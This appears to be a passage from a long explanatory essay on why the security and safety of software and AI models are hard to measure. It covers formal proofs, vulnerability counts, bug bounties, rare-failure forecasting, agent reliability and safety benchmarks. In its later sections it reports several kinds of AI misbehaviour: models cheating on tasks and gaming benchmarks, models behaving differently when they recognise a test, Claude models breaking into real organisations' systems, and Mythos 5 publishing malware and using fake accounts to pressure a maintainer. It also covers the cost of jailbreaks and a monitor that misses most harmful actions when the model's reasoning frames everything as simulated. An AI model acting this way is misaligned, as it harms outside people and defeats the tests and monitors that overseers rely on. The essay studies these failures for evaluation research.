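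Herley and van Oorschot reject the idea that adaptive attackers make a science of security impossible. Biologists and military researchers also study systems with adversaries, and they still have to test their claims against evidence. This is a good answer to people who want to exempt security from testing, but it doesn't show how to certify a system against attackers whose capabilities are still unknown.

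### Why every method misses something

A mathematical proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose. An engineer who tried to prove that the office lock opens only for codes issued to staff would fail because the maintenance code also opens it, and would probably find that code in the process. But a proof applies to a model of the system, and an attacker can exploit flaws in the real system that the model leaves out.

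The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof about its 8,700 lines of code. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts how researchers proved that seL4 kept secret information from leaking, and how four years later an attack called Spectre got around the guarantee. The proof did not cover timing, which Spectre exploits. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. The predictions can depend on secret data and slightly change how long the machine takes, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the secret.

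Herley and van Oorschot describe a similar failure in SSH, a widely used system for logging in to remote computers. Researchers attacked a version that others had proved secure. They sent small pieces of encrypted text, watched how the receiving computer reacted to errors, and extracted a little information each time. The security model had left out the different ways real programs report errors.

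Böhme generalises from such cases to nine reasons why a system can contain flaws despite credible assurances. Two concern the definition of security. The first is that people often don't recognise a requirement until someone violates it. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a photo-cropping tool, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped part stayed in the file, so someone who cropped a credit card number out of a photo might still have shared it. The second is that engineers who know the requirement must still turn it into precise rules. To restore seL4's guarantee against timing attacks, they would need a rule for every processor shortcut that might reveal a secret, including future ones.

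Another four concern the methods of checking. Proofs rest on assumptions, and one team identified nine assumptions in two "provably secure" security designs and showed how to exploit each of them. Methods also work at one level of detail, so they can miss flaws at another. SHA-3 is a highly regarded formula for computing digital fingerprints of data, but its most widely used implementation had a bug that let attackers run their own code. Testing covers only some of a program's behaviour. Suricata, a program that detects intruders on a network, went through years of automated testing with generated inputs before a person reading the code found a one-line bug that could crash it. Finally, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given security property, although engineers can settle the question for many particular programs.

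The last three reasons concern people. Engineers trust tools that may be faulty or malicious, such as the compiler that turns their code into a running program. Customers and managers want things besides security, especially speed. The security team for Microsoft's Edge browser found that turning off one speed feature could have blocked half the attacks seen against Google's Chrome. And a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

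Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. The nine reasons show how a flaw could escape notice, which doesn't prove that one always has, but they make the assumption a sensible default. Successful attacks on some well-defended software also support it. At a hacking contest in 2024, one person, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge.

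Böhme proposes treating each successful attack as a counterexample to the method that should have prevented it, much as a failed prediction is a counterexample to a scientific theory. After the discovery about cropped pictures, programmers would fix the cropping tool. They would also ask why their checks had missed the problem, and add a general check that anything a user deletes from a file is gone. Then they would look for the next counterexample. Böhme wants people to test proofs in the same way, by repeatedly attacking a verified program and correcting the proof's assumptions.

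This is good advice, and it explains why proofs are still worth having. Böhme counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built. But the cycle has no natural end. A year without a new counterexample may mean that the software has improved or that people have stopped looking hard.

### Counting known flaws

Nobody can measure security directly, so organisations rely on substitutes. The easiest is a count of known flaws. Most public counts use the *CVE* list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each published flaw an identifier.

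*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the number of CVEs published in 2026 had passed 100,000. *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) described this as more than double the 2025 figure. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) put the 2025 total at 48,185, which was a record at the time. By midyear, new CVEs were already running more than 46% above the original forecast for 2026, a pace that pointed to roughly 66,000 for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

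The number of reported software vulnerabilities doubled in a year, but this does not mean software became twice as dangerous. Much of the increase comes from AI tools that find flaws in code that has long been in use. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Record-keeping has changed too. According to the public tracker Zero Day Clock, more organisations may now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total even if the software stays the same.

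The number of known flaws depends on how many flaws exist and how hard people have looked for them. Suppose one program has 100 flaws and searchers have found half of them, while another has 1,000 and searchers have found 1%. The first has 50 known flaws and the second has 10, so the second looks safer. If the makers fix every known flaw, the first program still has 50 flaws and the second has 990.

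Researchers can try to estimate how many flaws nobody has found by comparing two searches. If two teams each find 20 flaws, and 10 of these are the same, each team seems to have found about half of what was there, which suggests a total of 40. But this assumes that a flaw one team finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second search. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs, which gives reason to doubt such assumptions. If both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, their findings will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low, leaving out the flaws that only a determined attacker would find.

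Counting only the flaws that attackers have used seems to measure real danger more closely. In Hinton's example, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had used three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck analysis (Garrity, 2026), counted 495 flaws across the whole CVE list for which the first evidence of use by attackers appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had used flaws that AI tools helped to find at a similar rate, 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

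The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because the 495 include flaws from earlier years, and attackers may take months or years to use the ones published in 2026. The ratio can also fall while the danger grows. Compared with the previous six months, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published flaws by 45%, so the ratio fell by about a quarter. Zero Day Clock reports the two numbers side by side and deliberately does not divide one by the other.

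Even the number of exploited flaws depends on who is counting. Talos found a 37% rise over a year in additions to the list kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of Garrity's 495 flaws, of which only 12 were on CISA's list. In December, none of the OpenEMR flaws were on the list despite the attacks on the decoys, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that attackers were leaving OpenEMR alone.

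These figures still help a hospital decide what to fix first. A flaw that attackers are already using should be fixed before one they have not used. But the figures do not show how secure the hospital will be after it has fixed everything on the list.

### Paying people to break in

In a *penetration test*, an organisation hires people to attack its system under agreed rules and for an agreed time. This tests the kind of limited claim that Herley allows. The system was insecure if the team gets in, but a failed attack is weaker evidence of security than it may seem. Suppose the owner believes there is a 90% chance that the system has a serious flaw, and that the team would find such a flaw half of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw is still about 82%. The owner also has to guess how often the team would find a flaw, because nobody knows what it missed.

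In a *bug bounty*, a company opens the test to anyone by offering a reward for reporting a flaw. If it offers $100,000 for a way into its system and nobody claims the reward, then perhaps nobody can find a way in for less than $100,000 worth of work. Böhme calls this an economic guarantee of security.

The underlying measure is the cost of a successful attack, or *cost to break*. It is more practical than a count of flaws because it is in dollars, so people can compare systems and weigh the cost of an attack against what the attacker stands to gain. A lock that costs $10,000 to defeat is good enough for a bicycle but not for a bank vault. The measure also suits systems that will never be perfect. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the goal for AI systems as making it difficult and costly for attackers to find new ways in, according to Goldman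 (2026) in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*.

Prices for iPhone and Android attacks suggest that the measure reflects actual security. Böhme reports that two brokers, who buy and resell methods of breaking into phones, were paying $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete attack that survives a restart, and that a third later offered $20 million. A senior Google security manager took the higher offer as a sign that defences were improving. For years, hackers also removed Apple's restrictions from each new iPhone within weeks of its release. By 2022, according to two researchers who had done it, a level of access that was once enough was only the starting point for another eight months of work.

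Prices also reflect demand, however. If a government suddenly wants to read more phones, brokers may offer more for attacks even though the phones are no harder to break into. An unclaimed reward doesn't show that no one has found a flaw, because a hacker who found one may have sold it to someone who pays better. The cost of developing an attack can also be spread over many victims, so a $3 million attack that works on a billion phones could cost as little as 0.3 cents per phone.

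Security tests also fail to give defenders the kind of limit they need. A clean test record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, which is what a safety engineer wants. A successful attack that cost $50,000 also sets an upper limit, since it shows that breaking in costs at most $50,000. But the defender needs a lower limit, an assurance that nobody can break in for less. Failed attempts are only weak evidence of that, since the next attacker may be cleverer or have better tools. If AI makes it cheaper to find flaws, last year's estimate of the cost of an attack may be far too high, even if the system's code has not changed.

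### Measuring the work instead of the result

Another substitute is to measure what an organisation does to protect its software. The best-known scheme is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, which Gary McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess first published in 2009. McGraw describes it in *BSIMM* as a study of existing security programmes, not a guide to setting one up. Researchers record which security activities companies carry out, such as reviewing code or training programmers, and a company can then compare its own activities with those of its peers. The fifteenth edition covered 121 organisations in eight industries, according to Black Duck's *BSIMM trends and recommendations*.

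Black Duck, which runs BSIMM and sells it as a service, says that every activity is in the model because several organisations carry it out. That makes BSIMM a good record of common practice, but it doesn't show that common practice prevents break-ins. In the late 1970s, for example, two computer scientists recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, and organisations required this for decades. Herley and van Oorschot report that when researchers examined real passwords, they found that the rules had not made people choose the random-looking strings they were meant to produce. A survey of common practice during those decades would still have recorded the rule as something that well-run organisations do.

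A direct test would compare break-ins at companies with high and low scores. The results would be hard to interpret. Banks, for example, probably spend more on security than most companies but also attract more attackers, so they could have the best defences and still suffer the most attacks.

In May 2026, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which McGraw co-founded, published *No Security Meter for AI*. The paper argues that a company cannot make an AI system secure by maximizing its score on a security benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Benchmarks measure narrow performance, and once they are public, their contents can end up in models' training data. The paper also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks without completing any of the tasks.

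The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when experts concentrated on penetration tests and one common kind of programming error. Over the following decades they moved on to examining code, then to analysing design risks, and eventually to process measures such as BSIMM. The institute expects AI security to develop similarly. It still doesn't expect this to produce a security meter, but it thinks companies can make real progress by finding and applying good assurance processes. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the institute's report good in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026).

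When security can't be measured, it is harder to tell which processes are good, as the password rules show. But engineers can judge some processes by whether they remove a particular kind of flaw. Böhme reports that errors in how programs handle memory account for about 80% of the flaws that attackers use. Some programming languages prevent most of these errors automatically, and engineers can check whether programs written in those languages have fewer memory errors without knowing how secure the programs are overall. Break-ins might still fall by much less than 80% because, as Böhme notes, attackers who lose one easy way in look for the next easiest.

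## What makes AI models harder to test than conventional software?

A tester of conventional software usually knows what the right output is. If a billing program charges a customer twice, that is a mistake, and a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. An AI model consists of a huge set of numbers, its *parameters*, so a programmer can't trace a mistake to a faulty line. A training program adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody writes full rules for what the outputs should be, and for many tasks this would be impossible.

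In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) gives the example of a system that distinguishes photos of cats from photos of dogs. When it mistakes a cat for a dog, its developers can't find where it went wrong, because they don't know what the individual parameters mean. They can retrain it on more pictures, but it will always get some wrong. A single mistake therefore doesn't show that the system is defective, and Wiesbrock concludes that testers can judge it only by its results over many pictures.

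Testers can't count a model's errors if they can't agree on the right answers. A photo of a pet has a correct label, but a chatbot's advice may be harder to judge. For example, someone might ask whether to stop taking a blood pressure drug that makes them dizzy. A good reply depends on their other illnesses, and two competent doctors may disagree about it.

### Too many inputs to try

Ashmore's small program had 134 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all within a day. A chatbot accepts any text, and a vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different 20-word messages. Most would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to try.

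*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robots and self-driving cars. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. If 40 features of a street can each take two values, such as wet or dry, there are about a trillion combinations. Dangerous situations are also rare, so most test data contain little information about them. A company can run more tests in a simulator, but according to the paper, differences between the simulator and the real world can make the risk look smaller than it is.

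The number of possible inputs would matter less if testers could sample them in the right proportions, because the rule of three depends only on the number of tests. Sampling in the wrong proportions distorts the measured accuracy. In Wiesbrock's example, a system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy would be 90.7%.

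The developer of a chatbot can't look up how often users will ask each kind of question. People ask chatbots about almost anything, and the mix of questions changes as they find new uses.

### Different answers to the same question

Conventional software normally gives the same output for the same input, so one test shows how it handles that input. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, normally picks each word at random, favoring more likely words. If a question draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, the model still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row on that question.

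Developers can often turn this randomness off, but some variation remains. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned it off wherever a model allowed, then ran every task five times. The models still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. One possible cause is rounding. A computer rounds as it adds up a long list of numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and that order can depend on how busy the server is. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, the small difference in the total may change which one the model produces.

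### New versions

When engineers change a conventional program, they can still rely on most of its old test results if they prove that the change affects only a few inputs. They have no comparable proof for a retrained model, because training may change any of its parameters, which could change its answer to any question.

A safety test of one version of an AI model can be a poor guide to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported how often several of them took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in a simulated hacking exercise. The rate rose from 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8, but fell from 82% for Claude Mythos 5 to 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

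### Graders that make mistakes

People can't read millions of answers, so testers use answer keys or have another AI model do the grading. Both methods produce errors. τ-bench is a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for a simulated airline. Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. Removing those tasks raised the models' accuracy significantly. The models also looked less overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were no longer graded as wrong.

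Even a low rate of grading errors can obscure a rare failure. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in a million, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among a million answers, the grader will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, at best, one correct alarm. People could check every flagged answer, but they would still miss any harmful answer that the grader had passed.

Some models also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to AISN's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A grader that checks only the final result would count undetected cheating as a success.

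### Once in a million conversations

Suppose that a chatbot produces a harmful output once in a million conversations. The chance that a test of 10,000 conversations will include at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The test will almost certainly find no harmful outputs. If the developer then releases the chatbot and people have a billion conversations with it, about 1,000 of those conversations will contain a harmful output.

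If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no harmful outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful outputs is still about three in 10,000. A rate that high would mean 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion conversations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million conversations with no harmful outputs, all correctly graded.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

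### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to close this gap by measuring how close a model came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so even when it answers a test question harmlessly, researchers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was. For most questions that probability is negligible, but for a few it is much higher, and those few often account for most of the danger. Jones and colleagues use the ten riskiest questions in a test to predict how risky the worst question will be in a much larger set.

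The prediction relies on a regular pattern in extreme values. If the riskiest question has a probability of 10⁻ᵏ of drawing the harmful answer, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 questions has one chance in 100 million (k = 8) and the riskiest of 1,000 has one chance in 10,000 (k = 4), each tenfold increase halves k. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have one chance in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have one in ten. A developer could therefore foresee harmful answers even if none appeared in testing.

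Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information could predict the riskiest request in a much larger set, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low in 72%. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer about a problem, but too rough to certify that a model meets a strict target.

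The forecast assumes that future questions will come from the same mix as the test questions. If people start using the model for something new, or an attacker rewords requests after each refusal, the riskiest questions may be of a kind the test never included. The forecast will then be too low, and the error won't be visible in the data. The forecast also assumes that the ten riskiest questions already follow the pattern, which may be false if the test is too small to include a rare but much more dangerous type of question.

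Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets of questions up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. A developer who tests 1,000 questions and expects a billion would be extrapolating to a set a million times larger, which is 1,000 times beyond the range they checked.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an older engineering method that breaks a rare event into more common ones. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 can be treated as the last of five steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The program draws a sample of inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to causing a failure. It then generates more inputs like those and repeats the selection. Five rounds of 20,000 inputs take 100,000 runs. Plain random testing would need about 10 million to estimate the same probability to within about 10%.

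The method needs a way to measure how close an input is to failure. An engineer studying a bridge can measure the load on a beam, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent. SCARCE builds this measure from labelled examples of safe and unsafe outputs. For chatbots, it uses the numbers a separate safety-checking model computes internally as it reads each answer.

Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on a program that reads handwritten digits. They could run a million tests on each image, so they knew the failure rate almost exactly, and it was about 0.40%. The older method estimated 0.96%, and its average error was 400 to 500 times larger than SCARCE's.

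The result for language models is harder to interpret. SCARCE's estimates of how often attackers would get harmful answers differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. In addition, 5% to 25% of the attack attempts in the data succeeded. Wang and colleagues made successful attacks rare by assuming that, for example, only one user in 1,000 was an attacker, so the experiment didn't test whether SCARCE can find a failure that almost never happens.

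SCARCE works only if unsafe answers look different from safe ones on its gauge. It also needs a correction factor, because what the gauge registers as unsafe doesn't exactly match what people would count as harmful. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one style of attack to another, the error was about 42%. They reduced it to 2.9% by recalculating the correction with labelled examples of the new style, but nobody can do this for an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

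Wang and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true rate. An estimate of one in 10,000 then suggests that the true rate is at least one in 200,000. But a safety engineer needs an upper limit on the true rate, and this result doesn't provide one.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Many AI failures are common enough to count directly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied such failures in AI *agents*, which are models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks. They argue that an average success rate leaves out too much information. An agent that fails on 10% of its tasks scores 90% whether it always fails on the same ones, which users could learn to avoid, or on different ones every day.

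Rabanser and colleagues borrow four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and measure them with twelve metrics. Some engineers use "reliability" to mean only the probability of working correctly, but Rabanser and colleagues use it more broadly. They use "safety" in a narrower sense, to mean the harm an agent does when it fails. They do not cover deliberate attacks.

| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
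|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Faulty tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Calibration (tasks it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time); discrimination (more confidence in successes than in failures); a score combining the two |
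| Safety | How much harm failures do | How often the agent follows the rules; how serious its violations are |

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. They used the 26 τ-bench tasks that are sound, and 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, different data formats and tools that failed at random.

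Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions made many perform worse. Calibration improved noticeably, although on GAIA some of the newest models had become worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

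Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the scoring. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for success or failure is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts at a task gets a consistency score of 0.36, while one that always fails gets a perfect 1 because its results never vary. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more useful, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0. The low score still matters to anyone who wants to leave such an agent unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own.

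Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and does the most serious kind of harm in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is one minus the frequency of violations times their severity, or 0.99. Including that in the average would raise the agent's overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers recommend treating safety as a separate requirement that a good score elsewhere can't offset.

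The newest models did better on safety, breaking the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones. Most violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds. But a language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Each benchmark also used only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might change the results.

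### What a safety score measures

Developers often report safety as a score on a benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for known risks, usually with prompts prepared in advance, and that just two test for unforeseen kinds of failure.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how bad a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes, so an insult and instructions for making a weapon may each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 grade severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

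A benchmark score is also easy to mistake for a failure rate in real use. A model that fails on 2% of a benchmark's prompts won't necessarily fail in 2% of conversations, because the benchmark's writers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. If only one real conversation in 10,000 resembles those prompts, the model would fail this way in about one conversation in 500,000. Yu and colleagues calculate that models with similar scores can differ tenfold in real risk when estimates of how often such conversations occur are included.

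Even a correct rate may measure the wrong thing. Many benchmarks count how often a model refuses a request or uses toxic language, and Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm to people. Benchmarks are still useful for finding known faults and checking whether a new version has fixed them, but they are poor evidence that a model has no others.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, scores a model's security by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable *jailbreak*, a technique that gets the model to give help its developer tried to block. To count, a jailbreak must work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand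 prompts. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for about $58 and $278, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

FAR.AI estimates that breaking either of the stronger models in this way would cost more than $14,000, but, as with any failed attack, someone might be able to do it for less. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many jailbreaks. FAR.AI calls the result a floor and says that a model that passes "is not certified secure".

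The comparison is still useful, because a gap this large between models under the same attacks is unlikely to be an artifact of the test. But it covers only one kind of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards withstood every attack, yet METR caught that model cheating more than any other.

### Models that may recognise a test

AI models can show signs of recognising a test, and this may change what they do. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, models seemed more likely to take harmful actions once they had concluded that the situation was simulated. A model might instead behave better if it thinks someone is grading it. It could then pass the test and still be dangerous, like a learner who drives carefully only when an examiner is in the car.

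If a model often identifies its input as a likely test during evaluations but rarely does so in ordinary use, the evaluations measure its behaviour under unusual conditions, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

Models can also treat the real world as a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find secret information on another computer. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, and later searched about 481 million records of model activity without finding any others as serious.

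The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and added clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. It went ahead much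 less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one, which produced the 82% for Mythos 5 and the 33% for Mythos 5.1.

Those rates are hard to interpret. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the exercise can't cleanly distinguish a model that would attack real people from one that attacks only when it correctly believes no real people are involved. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour.

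The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident that July. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the episode in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, since testers would otherwise excuse bad behaviour whenever a model gave a convenient reason.

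Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better. The models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Either would improve test results, so the results alone can't show which explanation is right.

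Reading a model's reasoning can help, but it can also mislead. When researchers ran one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, on the record of the real incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When they removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

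More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise, but they can also be more dangerous. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After some agents used that access against real people, the institute paused its riskiest security tests and tightened the controls on internet access. The new controls make the tests safer, but may also make them easier to distinguish from real use.

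## What does "as safe as a human" mean?

Even when a machine's failure rate is known exactly, society still has to choose a standard for judging whether it is safe enough. It could require the machine to do no harm, to do less harm than the average person, to match a careful and competent person, or to be as safe as is reasonably practicable.

### Four standards

No useful machine can meet a standard of no harm at all. Only a car that never moves is certain never to hit anyone, and only prescription software that refuses every request is certain never to renew the wrong drug. Refusing can also cause harm, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine may have a stroke. Testing couldn't confirm perfect safety anyway, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

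Officials don't ask for perfection from self-driving cars. The Department for Transport's consultation on safety rules for Great Britain, *Automated vehicles* (2026), calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel that included lawyers, philosophers and car-industry executives, thought cars that never crash might exist one day. Until then, it was willing to accept unavoidable risks, provided the cars did less harm than human drivers.

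A machine is *better than the average human* if it does less harm per mile or per decision than people do as a group. This is the easiest standard to quantify, because an analyst can divide all crashes by all miles without deciding who drives well.

Matching *a careful and competent human* is harder, because the comparison leaves out drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also harder to check. Police record crashes, but nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so careful drivers have no official crash rate.

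*As safe as reasonably practicable* means that the maker must take every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes, no matter how the machine compares with people. The English Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Suppose that fitting a $200 sensor to a million cars would prevent 50 deaths, at $4 million per death prevented. US transport officials value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their figure the maker should fit the sensor, even if its cars are already ten times safer than human drivers.

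The same reasoning can excuse a dangerous machine if every improvement is very expensive, so British safety regulators combine the standard with an upper limit on risk. The standard's advantage is that engineers can often spot a missing precaution long before a car has driven enough miles to have a meaningful crash rate. But even after taking every precaution, they won't know how much risk is left.

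### Which human?

The average driver is worse than most people probably imagine, because a small number of dangerous drivers can raise the average a lot. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people drive the same distance each year and have 100 crashes between them. The riskiest 10% of drivers cause 40% of the crashes. The other 900 drivers cause 60 crashes, so they crash at two thirds of the average rate:

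(60 / 900) ÷ (100 / 1,000) = 2/3

Nine in ten of these drivers are safer than average. The risky tenth crash at four times the average rate, which is six times the rate of the other nine-tenths.

Suppose a company now offers a self-driving car that crashes at 80% of the average rate. It can truthfully advertise the car as 20% safer than human drivers, but the car crashes 20% more often than the 900 safer drivers do. Whether it makes the roads safer depends on who switches to it.

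| Who switches | Crashes by people still driving | Crashes by self-driving cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everyone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the 100 risky drivers | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Only the 900 safer drivers | 40 | 72 | 112 |

If only the safer drivers switch, crashes rise by 12%, even though the car is safer than the average driver. Cautious people may be the keenest to buy a car advertised as safe, though a robotaxi waiting outside a bar may mostly replace drunk drivers. A car that matched the 900 safer drivers could not increase total crashes, whoever switched, as long as nobody travelled more than before. This is a good practical reason to use the careful driver, rather than the average one, as the standard.

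The Department for Transport also prefers the careful driver as the standard, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. It cites figures from the robotaxi company Waymo as evidence that some self-driving cars already outperform the average driver, but that doesn't establish whether they match a careful one.

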